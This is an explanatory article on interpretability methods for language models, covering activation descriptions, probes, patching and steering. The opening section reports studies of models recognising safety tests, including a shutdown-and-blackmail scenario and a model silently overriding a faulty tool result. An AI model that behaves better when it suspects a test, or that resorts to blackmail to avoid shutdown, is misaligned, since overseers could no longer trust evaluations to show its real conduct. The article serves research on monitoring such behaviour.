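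Developers want to know if a model recognises a safety test, because a model that does might behave better than it would in real use. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which gives it a chance to blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and wrote nothing about a test, but the autoencoder's description of its activations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

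To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the activations at 50 random tokens in each response. They counted the response as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions clearly referred to an evaluation. According to Anthropic, this happened in 16% of tests of destructive coding and on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations on Claude.ai. The rate exceeded 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and the model never mentioned a test on seven of those ten.

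The researchers checked the measure in two other ways. First, they steered the model by adding a direction to its activations, which they derived from the difference between prompts that told the model it was in a test and prompts that did not. Steering towards awareness of being tested raised the measure on all six evaluations, and steering away lowered it. Second, they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were within the noise.

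Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state distinguishes tests from real use, but they deny that these checks show that it is a belief. A state that represented artificial wording or benchmark formatting could respond in the same way. The objection is fair, especially for SWE-bench, where some descriptions named the benchmark. A model might recognise a well-known benchmark's format without concluding anything about its own situation. The steering result fits a representation of testing more closely, but it doesn't show that the model had concluded it was in a test.

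The percentages do not measure how strongly the model suspects a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the rule of counting any of 50 tokens as arbitrary and recommend using the measure only for comparisons. On the blackmail test, the measured rate was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test. Even tokens next to such a remark had descriptions with no sign of awareness, so the absence of such signs is weak evidence that the model suspects nothing.

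The method avoids the risk that asking the model about a test will create the suspicion that it is being tested. The verbalizer might still infer a test from the clues on its own, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this is less likely because it receives one activation, not the whole conversation.

Available compute limits how many activations researchers can check. The verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens for each activation, while the Jacobian lens needs only a fixed matrix calculation, so monitoring with the lens takes less compute.

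### From a description to behaviour

Researchers can edit a description to test whether it matters to the model's output. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its instructions revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with no change or with a random vector added instead.

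This is better evidence that the model uses the state than a good reconstruction is, because the edit did not include the answer the model should give. Šekrst and Geld point out that the model could be responding to the added vector as it would to a new instruction. In that case, the experiment would show that the state affects the choice, but not that the state is a belief about rewards.

In another case, a faulty tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand, and the researchers confirmed this by tracing which internal features contributed to the output. Descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch rather than planned to deceive.

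Even an accurate description may reveal little about what the model would do in other circumstances. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected cases where ordinary prompts led to unexpected behaviour and tested what changed it. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a function in 26 of 30 attempts when its parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". The researchers then asked an AI agent to predict the effects of such changes from the original transcript. Giving the agent activation oracles, autoencoders or sparse autoencoders did not improve its predictions.

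The tools usually identified both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely how they were connected. Autoencoder descriptions explicitly stated that the part of the prompt caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done if the prompt had been different.

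## Does a probe show that the model is using what the probe finds?

A written description of an activation can mention anything, so readers have to work out which claims to trust. A probe tests for one property that researchers choose in advance, such as whether a sentence is true. They can easily measure its accuracy by comparing its results with known labels. But even a very accurate probe may be detecting information that the model never uses.

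### How a linear probe works

To build a truth probe, researchers collect sentences and label each one 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. They run the model on every sentence and record the activation h at one layer and one token, often the last. A linear probe, the most common kind, turns h into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here w is a vector as long as h, and b is a single number. Training leaves the language model alone and adjusts only w and b, to make the average of this loss as small as possible:

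loss = −y · ln p − (1 − y) · ln(1 − p)

where y is the label. If w · h + b is 2, for example, p is about 0.88. The loss is then 0.13 if the sentence is true and 2.13 if it is false, so confident mistakes cost the most. Researchers often add a penalty for large values in w, to keep the probe from fitting accidents of the sample. They then measure its accuracy on sentences that they kept out of training.

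Training and testing a probe doesn't involve the model's later layers, so a probe can find information that those layers don't use. Suppose an activation has two numbers, both 1 for a plural subject and both −1 for a singular one, and the later layers use only the first. A probe that uses only the second will always be right, but setting that number to zero would not change whether the model chooses "is" or "are".

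A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang measured this with control tasks. They gave every word a random tag and trained probes to predict the tags from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe had to memorise which tag went with which word. A linear probe and a small neural network both scored about 97% on real parts of speech, such as noun and verb. On the random tags, the linear probe scored about 71% and the network about 93%. The network's success on parts of speech is much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's, because the network could learn even random tags almost as well.

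Control tasks don't test whether the model uses the information. Yanai Elazar and colleagues tried to test that in 2021 with a method they called amnesic probing. They trained a linear probe on BERT's activations and removed the direction it had found:

h′ = h − [(w · h) / (w · w)] · w

They trained another probe on the altered activations, removed its direction too, and repeated this until linear probes did no better than guessing. Then they had BERT make its predictions from the resulting activations.

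Before phrase-boundary information was removed, a probe could tell whether a word began a phrase about 85% of the time, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. Removing this information left BERT's word-prediction accuracy at about 94%. Removing broad parts of speech cut it to about 62%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to about 90%. So BERT relied on parts of speech for this task and apparently not on phrase boundaries, at least in the form the probes had found. Across the properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much removing the property affected BERT's predictions.

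### Answers that leave the information out

Researchers can also compare a probe's output with the model's answer to a direct question. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) makes this comparison for six open models, each before and after post-training (the stages that turn a model trained on raw text into an assistant). One task was to classify a German text as written by a person or an AI.

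Probes separated human texts from AI texts well, but the models' answers did not, and often gave more weight to "AI" for human texts than for AI ones. A general bias against answering "AI" can't explain this reversal, because it would affect every text alike. Classifiers that used only words and short word sequences also did well, so the texts contained plenty of information that the models could have used in their answers.

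Some of the gap in accuracy between a probe and the model's answers may come from the probe's extra training. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes on Llama 3.1 8B labelled queries by the capabilities they require, on three scales. The probes got all three labels right for 94% of queries, compared with 68% for the model when it received four examples and had to answer in words. Only the probes were right on about 30% of queries, and only the model on about 4%. But four examples may not clearly show where one label ends and the next begins, while a probe can learn those boundaries from its training data.

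Laubrock's training experiment suggests that a model can learn to use such information fairly easily. He added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments about news texts to a model's training data. The model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages but became inverted on chat messages, while probe results at the positions of the text itself changed little. The training had therefore changed how the model used the information in its answers.

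*Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) uses decoding methods to find something like a written transcript in the middle layers of models that process speech. Models with a clearer transcript-like signal tended to recall facts from speech better, with a correlation of up to 0.70. But the researchers did not alter the signal to see whether recall changed, and they say that decoding alone does not show that the models use it.

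### Probes for truth

Truth probes attracted attention because they seemed able to reveal what a model believes regardless of what it says. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search, an influential method that needs no labels. This matters because a probe trained on human labels might learn to predict people's judgments instead of the model's.

The method turns each question into two texts, x⁺ with the answer "yes" and x⁻ with the answer "no". The researchers subtract the average activation for each answer, so that the probe can't simply detect which word is present. They then train it to minimise

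L = [p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second term prevents the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01.

Across six models and ten sets of questions, these probes were on average about four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. They also stayed accurate when misleading prompts made the models answer wrongly. Burns and colleagues concluded that the method could recover knowledge a model had but did not express.

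Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark took a different approach in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), using labelled statements about subjects such as cities, translations and the sizes of numbers. In the models they studied, activations for true and false statements formed separate clusters. They calculated a direction from one cluster to the other:

w = mean of h over true statements − mean of h over false statements

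Probes trained on one subject often worked on others. When the researchers added a direction found by such a probe to the activations for a false statement, the model became more likely to label the statement true. This is better evidence that the model uses the direction than a probe's accuracy is, though it comes from prompts that asked the model to label statements as true or false.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024), Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested whether earlier methods would generalise. Probes trained on labelled statements failed on negated sentences. Probes trained with contrast-consistent search could reach a low loss on statements paired with their negations and still label many of the statements wrongly.

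Suppose a probe answers "yes" with certainty to every question that mentions an animal and "no" to every other question. Its two probabilities for each question are always 1 and 0, so the formula gives it a loss of zero, although it has learned nothing about truth. Training may find such a probe if the activations contain a direction that allows it. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that this problem also occurs in practice. When they inserted the opinion of a character named Alice into the prompts, probes often learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the correct answer.

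A failure to generalise does not mean that the information is missing. Laubrock also tested true and false statements with and without negation, and his probes identified the true ones almost perfectly in every model. Before post-training, several models did not use this information in their answers. Post-training corrected the answers, and by the middle layers the correction was at the token positions after the statement, where the model handles the question and prepares its answer. The probes were therefore about equally accurate whether or not the model's answers reflected what the probes found.

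### Four things that usually go together

Even a probe that works on new statements may not be tracking their truth. It could be tracking what the model would answer, what a speaker in the text believes, or what people commonly say. For a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of France", all four are the same, so training on sentences like this can't determine which one the probe learns. The four differ in the following cases, assuming a capable model that knows the ordinary facts and follows the user's instructions.

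| Statement and setting | Is it true? | Would the model say yes? | Does the speaker believe it? | Do people commonly say it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A teacher says that the Earth is larger than the Moon, after the user has told the model to give the opposite of every real answer. | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A member of a flat-earth society sincerely says that the Earth is flat. | No | No | Yes | No |
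| A neurologist mentions, in order to reject it, the idea that people use only 10% of their brains. | No | No | No | Yes |
| A commentator says that a famous record still stands, unaware that someone broke it this morning. | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The teacher's statement separates the model's answer from the other three, the flat-earther's separates the speaker's belief, and the neurologist's separates common opinion, so together they separate every pair. A model trained before this morning has no information about the new record unless the prompt supplies it, so a truth probe can at best track what the model's information supports.

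Marks and Tegmark tried to rule out the possibility that their truth probes merely detected familiar wording. They trained other probes to tell likely text from unlikely text, and these did poorly at telling true statements from false ones. That makes the familiar-wording explanation less plausible, but the truth probes could still be detecting common opinion, because a myth can be a familiar idea even when its wording is new to the model.

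### When the direction for truth flips

The case with the teacher resembles an experiment by Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They gave Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, yes-or-no questions about basic science, each followed by "Yes" in one version and "No" in another. They recorded the activations at the answer token and trained a linear probe to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. To follow the probe's performance through a conversation, they calculated

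margin = sum over questions of [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

where φ is the probe's score before it becomes a probability, a⁺ is the correct answer to question q and a⁻ is the incorrect one. If a correct answer scores 3 and an incorrect one −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores change places, it adds −5.

With no earlier conversation, the probe cleanly separated correct answers from incorrect ones. The researchers then told the model that it was opposite day and showed it two questions with false answers, including one that the Earth is about a million times larger than the sun. On new questions, the probe then scored incorrect answers higher than correct ones. A probe for ethical answers flipped in the same way. Both probes seemed to track which answer was appropriate in the conversation.

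Lampinen and colleagues tried to fix this by adding opposite-day examples to the probe's training data, with the labels still based on the facts. The resulting direction marked correct answers in both settings. They then replayed a published conversation in which another model discussed its own consciousness, and one in which a model talked about the power of chakras and ended up describing itself as a god. The probe still worked on general questions about science and the model's identity, but it flipped again on questions related to the conversations, such as whether the model experiences qualia (subjective conscious experience).

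The researchers also used the chakra conversation partly because nobody can check a model's answer about qualia against an agreed fact. The flip appeared as soon as the probe could reliably decode correct answers, about a third of the way through the layers, and lasted through the later layers. It was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion version changed little.

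The model's weights and stored knowledge stayed the same throughout, so the conversation could not have reversed the probe's readings if the probe had been measuring stored knowledge. The model may have temporarily represented the false answers as true. The direction may instead have marked whichever answer suited the model's current role, or the model may have begun to represent truth along a different direction. Each explanation concerns the model's state at one point in a conversation.

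Another experiment favours the explanation based on roles. In a scripted argument between two copies of a language model about whether they were conscious, the probe's readings swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. It would be strange for a model to gain and lose a belief with each reply. Science-fiction stories presented as the model's own work, written at the user's request, changed the readings much less than conversations in which the model appeared to play a part. Friedman and Duede's standard for people is that belief stays much the same across contexts. By that standard, the probe was tracking something closer to acceptance than to belief.

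The results still don't show which state the model would use to produce an answer, because the researchers supplied an answer before taking their readings. They also couldn't rule out that the question shifted the model's representations. In separate tests that steered activations before the answer, the same direction could have opposite effects on behaviour at different points in some conversations. Those tests used different token positions from the probe, so they don't show that the probe's own directions affected the answers.

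Contrast-consistent search did no better. It usually scored below chance on questions related to a long conversation, and it sometimes failed on general questions too. Anyone using a truth probe as a safety monitor would have to show that it still works in the conversations they want to monitor, which may be much longer and stranger than its training examples.

### The same information in different formats

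A probe may also accurately detect information that the model can't report. Paul Bogdan and Jack Lindsey, who both worked on *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that a model can hold the same information in different formats, only one of which it can report. Anthropic makes the similar but more cautious claim that Claude will mention what is in the J-space if someone asks what it is thinking about, while representations outside the J-space are "less reportable".

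In the earlier swap experiments, the small J-space part of a direction such as "China" had most of the effect on the model's answers. A probe trained to detect China could reach high accuracy using only the larger remaining part, because it is trained to separate the examples, and that part may separate them just as well.

The forum post *Models are blind outside the J-space, NLAs aren't* applies the same division to Llama-3.3-70B. Its author split directions for concepts such as "secrecy", "elephants" and "democracy" into a J-space part and a remainder, to test whether a natural language autoencoder (NLA) could describe what the model couldn't report. The author concludes that the model can't report the remainder but the autoencoder can describe it. If this is right, a model may fail to mention something that a probe or an autoencoder detects because it is unable to report it, rather than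 because it is hiding it.

A model may also use more than one mechanism for the same fact. The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified self and that's not a bug* reports that Anthropic found Claude uses one mechanism for the fact that bananas are yellow and a separate one to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. A truth probe trained on statements might detect the result of the second mechanism and miss that of the first. It would then poorly predict what the model will say when asked what colour bananas are.

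### Features that seem to mark reasoning

Researchers who look for signs of reasoning inside a model often start much as they would with a truth probe, by comparing activations for two kinds of text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, tested the results of such comparisons. They ranked the features of sparse autoencoders by how much more active they were on text with worked-out reasoning than on other text:

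d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on other text) / pooled standard deviation

They kept the top 100 features for each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. These features separated the two kinds of text, but a feature that detects "wait", "but" or "let" might do the same, since those words are common when a model reasons in writing.

Ma and colleagues therefore took a few of the words that most strongly activated each feature and inserted them into text that contained no reasoning. Depending on the combination, this activated 45 to 90% of the features. For some of the others, they asked a language model to guess what the feature detected and write examples that would disprove the guess. One kind of counterexample sounded like reasoning but contained none, such as a chatty complaint about a noisy coffee machine. The other kept the logic of a piece of reasoning but changed its wording,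 which made the feature less active.

No feature met all three of the study's requirements: being active on reasoning, inactive on text that only resembles reasoning, and stable when the wording changes. These are strict requirements for a single feature, and a model might represent reasoning in a combination of many features.

Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason why sparse autoencoders could miss such a combination. To keep its list of features short, the autoencoder pays a penalty for every active one. In their simplified version, each number x in the activation becomes

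z = sign(x) · max(|x| − λ/2, 0)

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose λ/2 is 0.2 and the word "wait" contributes 1 along a single direction. The autoencoder keeps 0.8 of it. If the rest of the reasoning contributes 0.1 along each of 100 other directions, it has the same total length as the contribution from "wait", but every one of its numbers becomes zero.

Real autoencoders are more complicated, so this shows how the failure could arise but not how often it does. Steering the highest-ranked features also made little difference to the models' benchmark scores. Someone using one of the word-driven features to monitor a model's reasoning might learn only that the model had written "wait", which is already visible in the transcript.

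## What does activation patching establish about the unaltered run?

Unlike a probe, activation patching can test whether later layers use the information in an activation. Researchers replace an activation in one run with the activation from the same place in another run and measure how the output changes. The Jacobian lens swaps described earlier work on a similar principle. However, patching creates a new run, so researchers have to infer from it what happened in the unaltered run.

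The usual setup needs two prompts that differ in one respect. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, use "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". The experiment has three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the Eiffel Tower prompt and the researchers save its activations.
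2. In the corrupted run, the model reads the Colosseum prompt.
3. In the patched run, the model reads the Colosseum prompt again, but the researchers replace one activation with the saved one.

A common way to measure the output is to subtract the logit of "Rome" from the logit of "Paris". Suppose this difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run. The recovery score is

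recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 4.5 / 6 = 75%

In the corrupted run, "Rome" was about 7 times as probable as "Paris". After the patch, "Paris" was about 12 times as probable as "Rome". If several activations carry the answer, each could score 75% or more, so a score of 75% doesn't mean that this activation contributes 75% of the clean run's preference for "Paris".

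### Restoring and corrupting

Restoring the clean activation to the corrupted run shows that the activation carries enough information about the Eiffel Tower to change the answer while the rest of the run is still about the Colosseum. Researchers can also do the reverse by putting the Colosseum activation into the Eiffel Tower run and checking whether the model stops answering "Paris". Corrupting the run this way is a more direct test of an occurrent reading because it starts from the unaltered run and changes one activation.

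The two tests can give conflicting results. Suppose components A and B can each supply "Paris" without the other, so the logit difference is 4 if at least one has its clean activation and −2 if neither does.

| What the researchers do | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Leave the clean run alone | 4 |
| Corrupt A in the clean run | 4 |
| Corrupt A and B in the clean run | −2 |
| Restore only A in the corrupted run | 4 |

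If either of two components, A or B, is enough to produce the answer, corrupting A alone changes nothing, even though A was active and contained the answer. A researcher who ran only this test might wrongly conclude that A had no information about the city. If the model instead needs both components, corrupting either one ruins the answer, and restoring either one alone does nothing. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) therefore endorses earlier advice to test both by corrupting components and by restoring them.

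### Backup components and self-repair

In the table, A and B both carry the answer all along, but in real models a second component may do little until the first one fails. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer, another often compensated. (Attention layers bring information from earlier token positions to the current one.) They saw this even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and might have explained the compensation.

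In one task studied in GPT-2 Small, the prompt mentions Mary and John going to a store and breaks off just as John gives someone a bottle of milk. The model should answer "Mary". A few attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, copy the name to the output and are called name movers. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes two ways in which later heads compensate when the name movers are removed. Backup heads attend more to the name and raise its logit. Negative heads, which normally lower the name's logit, attend less to the name and so lower its logit less. As with Martin's electro-fink, the test causes a change that would not otherwise have happened.

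*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures how common this is in Pythia-1B, using a million tokens of the model's training data. It compares each head's direct effect, the amount its output adds to a token's logit, with the fall in that logit when the head is ablated. If a head adds 1 and the logit falls by only 0.3, later components made up the other 0.7. This kind of repair happened for many heads in later layers, but it was imperfect and usually left a small, noticeable drop. A precise measurement may therefore find an effect even when the model's answer stays the same.

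Researchers have two ways around the problem. They can calculate a head's direct effect from the unaltered run, because the residual stream is a sum and each head's contribution to it is known. This misses the head's effects through later layers. They can also corrupt a component while holding suspected backups at their values from the unaltered run, so that the backups can't compensate.

### Dormant pathways

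Patching can also lead to the opposite error, where the output changes as expected although the unaltered run never used the route that the patch opened. Makelov and colleagues showed how this happens when researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole activation. If v is a direction of length 1, the patch is

h′ = h + [v · (h(source) − h)] · v

Their toy network takes in a number x and returns the same number. It has three hidden units, with h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and its output is

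y = 2 · h₂ + h₃

The first unit has no connection to the output. The second has one but is always zero, so h₃ does all the work.

In the plane of h₁ and h₂, every input gives a point on the line h₂ = 0. If researchers patch from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along the diagonal between the two axes, the point moves from (1, 0) to (3, 2) and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Neither unaltered run used h₂, even though the patch appears to have found where the network stores its input. Patching h₁ alone would move the point to (5, 0), and patching h₂ alone would leave it at (1, 0). The output would stay at 1 in both cases. The diagonal patch works because h₁ differs between the two runs and h₂ can affect the output.

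Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on the sentences about Mary and John. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it produces a chosen change in the output. They looked for a direction that carries the order of the names, first in an MLP layer, which processes each token position separately, then in the residual stream just after that layer. They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name.

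| What the researchers patch | MLP activation | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three patches reversed the preference on average. In the MLP, most of the effect came from a part of the direction that can't affect the output by itself, and replacing the whole activation slightly increased the model's preference for the right name.

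Directions like this are easy to find. The MLP activation has 3,072 numbers and the layer's output only 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions are disconnected from the output. DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect after the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers.

Makelov and colleagues consider another explanation, that the MLP might contain two sets of directions that both carry the order of the names and normally cancel out, so that patching one set ends the cancellation. The route would then also be in use in the unaltered run. They think this is unlikely because, by their argument, such a direction should exist in every MLP layer between two communicating components, and it would be surprising if all those layers took part. They recommend patching the residual stream and confirming the result by other means.

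### A reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), the developers of DAS, objected to the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the test of removing a direction's disconnected part to h₃ in the toy network, which does carry the input. Patching h₃ from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. With the disconnected part removed, the output rises only to 1.8, which is 20% of the original change. By this test, h₃ would count as an illusion too, even though it is the correct answer.

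The calculation leaves the shortened direction at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1 restores the full effect of h₃, but also that of the misleading diagonal. Without rescaling, the diagonal keeps 40% of its effect, more than h₃ does. Either way, the test can't pick out the right direction in this network. Makelov and colleagues point out that rotating the toy network's hidden units would make the diagonal take the role of h₃. They rely instead on evidence that the components of real models, such as attention heads and MLP layers, perform different functions.

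Wu and colleagues also regard patching the MLP direction as a null result, because it changed GPT-2's answer only 4.2% of the time. They warn that a percentage reduction in preference can be large even when the preference barely changes. For example, a fall in the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction of about 50%. But GPT-2's average logit difference on this task was about 3.5, and the patch cut it nearly in half, which is a large change. Makelov and colleagues add that three components with this effect would together reverse the answer.

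Their criticism of a second experiment is stronger. In it, Makelov and colleagues trained directions to change the facts a larger GPT-2 recalled, but they trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction trained this way may only return the other run's answer. The experiment on names doesn't have this problem, because it tested the direction on new names and sentences.

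The two groups still disagree about whether these directions are artefacts or reflect how networks represent things, and about how often they mislead researchers, but they agree about GPT-2. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, patching in the residual stream changed about 70% of answers, while patching in the MLP changed 4%. They concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about the order of the names. So neither group's results support an occurrent reading of the MLP direction.

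### Activations that no input produces

Even the correct patch in the toy network creates an unnatural state. Patching h₃ from the run on 5 into the run on 1 gives (1, 0, 5), although h₁ and h₃ are equal for every real input. This mismatch is harmless because h₁ can't affect the output. More generally, according to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025), a patch that pushes activations away from their natural distribution is harmless to many claims if later layers ignore the difference, but pernicious if it switches on a hidden pathway.

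They found that three common methods produce unnatural activations: DAS, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and adding the average difference between two classes. They illustrate the last method with a small network that assigns an input to class A if any of three hidden units is active. The third unit is inactive for every natural input. Adding the average difference to two inputs from class B makes the network assign both to class A, but it does so for one of them only because the third unit becomes active. A researcher who looked only at the output would count both as successes.

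Measuring how far a patched activation lies from natural ones can fail to identify misleading patches. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this check by adding pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt without patching, and switching them off showed which patches had succeeded because of them. On sentences where the model had to choose "he" or "she", two standard distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at identifying these misleading patches, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The misleading patches tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones.

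Liu and Chen had more success with a test of the later layers. They held each neuron in those layers within the range it takes in natural runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of their natural range. In the three larger models, it scored 0.39 to 0.70 when every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural.

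They then applied the test to models without planted pathways. At most 0.8% of successful standard patches depended heavily on out-of-range activity. This is some evidence against one kind of hidden pathway, but the same test had caught at most 2.6% of the misleading patches whose neurons stayed in range. Searching for unusual directions is also riskier. In Qwen2.5-7B, Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the direction it normally finds or the few directions along which activations vary most. About 30% of its successful patches on the choice between "is" and "are" then looked suspect, though nobody knows the true mechanism in these cases.

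### Mappings that can fit any network

Researchers also use patching to argue that a network carries out a particular algorithm, an approach called causal abstraction. They match each variable in the algorithm to part of the network's activations. They then change one variable in the algorithm, patch the matching activations in the network, and count how often the algorithm and the network give the same answer.

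Researchers usually require the matching between network and algorithm to be linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without such a restriction, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for the task it solves. The proof assumes that every layer preserves all the information about the input and can still lead to every output, that the possible inputs can be listed, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps.

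They also found perfect matches in practice. With a flexible non-linear mapping, language models with random weights agreed 100% of the time with an algorithm for the task about Mary and John, which those models can't do. The agreement must have come from the mapping, much as a powerful probe can memorise random tags. The theorem shows only that a perfect mapping exists, not that researchers could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. But the random models also passed on examples kept out of training, so testing on such examples isn't enough to rule out false matches.

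### Average effects and particular runs

Joshi and colleagues use a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to set out how strong a claim each method can support. The first rung covers associations, such as a probe's accuracy. The second covers interventions, and they place patching there because it measures how an edit changes a model's output on average over a set of prompts. The third covers counterfactuals about a particular case, such as whether the output the model gave to one prompt would have been different if a certain activation had been different.

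According to Joshi and colleagues, a successful patch shows that changing a component is enough to change the behaviour under the conditions tested. It doesn't show that the component is necessary, or the only one that could have this effect. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they found that 47% to 54% used language that could suggest more than the method supported. The figure depends on how one treats conventional phrases such as "the circuit", and it is rough because language models did most of the classification.

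An occurrent reading is about one run, so it seems to need counterfactual evidence, the third rung of Pearl's causal ladder. Joshi and colleagues hold that standard patching can't provide this evidence without a model of which hidden factors to keep fixed. That requirement seems too strict for a question about a single vector, because once the weights and the prompt are fixed, a transformer's computation has no hidden factors left to infer. Researchers can repeat the run exactly, change one activation and see whether the output would have been different.

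Researchers can't conclude as easily that a concept made the difference, because the new activation may differ from the old one in several ways. Even a correct counterfactual can miss something the model used. In the example with A and B, A was supplying the answer "Paris", but the model would have given that answer without A too.

### Which designs support an occurrent claim

| Design | Result | What it supports |
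|---|---|---|
| Corrupt an activation in the clean run, using a prompt that differs only in X | The answer changes as X predicts | An occurrent claim that the run used information about X from that place |
| The same | The answer stays the same | No conclusion, unless the researchers have ruled out backups |
| Restore a clean activation to a corrupted run | The answer recovers | A claim that the activation carries usable information about X, but not that the clean run depended on it |
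| Patch a direction found by training | The answer changes | Only a response to intervention, until patching the whole activation has a similar effect and checks on later layers find no hidden pathway |
| Patch through a flexible non-linear mapping | The network agrees with an algorithm | No claim about the network's own algorithm without further evidence |

Suppose the model in the credit card case writes a fake function. To test whether the activation that the lens labelled "fake" contributed to this, researchers would need a very similar prompt that leads the same model to write honest code. They could then put the activation from the honest run into the original run. If the model now wrote a working function, the original run had depended on something in that activation, though perhaps not on anything to do with fakery. Swapping only the component along the "fake" direction would test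 the label more closely, but with a greater risk of activating a pathway that the model had not been using.

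## What does steering show about a model that is not being steered?

Patching replaces an activation with one from another run. Steering adds a chosen direction to whatever activation the model computes:

h′ = h + α · v

Here v is the direction, and α sets how far the activations move along it. A negative α moves them the opposite way. Researchers usually make this change at every token while the model writes, so they can look for effects on whole answers.

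A common way to find v is to compare prompts that differ in one respect. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, describes a dataset about impatience, in which one question offers $10 now or $100 after a week. Researchers run the model on this question with the impatient answer filled in, run it again with the patient answer, and record the activation at the answer token each time. They repeat this for other questions (Braun used 250 per vector) and average the differences:

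v = mean of [h(impatient answer) − h(patient answer)]

With α = 1, steering therefore moves the average "patient" activation to where the average "impatient" one is.

Researchers can then plot a dose-response curve, which shows how often the behaviour occurs at each value of α. Suppose a model chooses the $10 in 5% of cases without steering, 30% at α = 2 and 90% at α = 6. A steady rise like this is good evidence that the vector influences the choice, but it doesn't show that the vector has this role when nobody is steering. For that, researchers also need to know how far the model's own activations extend along v:

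c = (v · h) / (v · v)

Steering raises c by exactly α. If c never exceeds 1 in ordinary runs, most of the curve describes states that the model doesn't reach without steering.

### From what a vector causes to what the model represents

Researchers often infer from "adding v produces behaviour B" that "the model represents B when v is active". For example, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) finds that hallucination, deception and power-seeking are among the easiest behaviours to steer, and infers that they have "distinct, coherent representations" in the model. But a model can get a fact wrong in many ways, so many kinds of disturbance might make it hallucinate. Steering also often failed to make models start every sentence with a vowel, yet a model that can follow that instruction from a user must keep track of the rule somehow. Ease of steering is therefore a poor guide to whether a model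 represents a behaviour.

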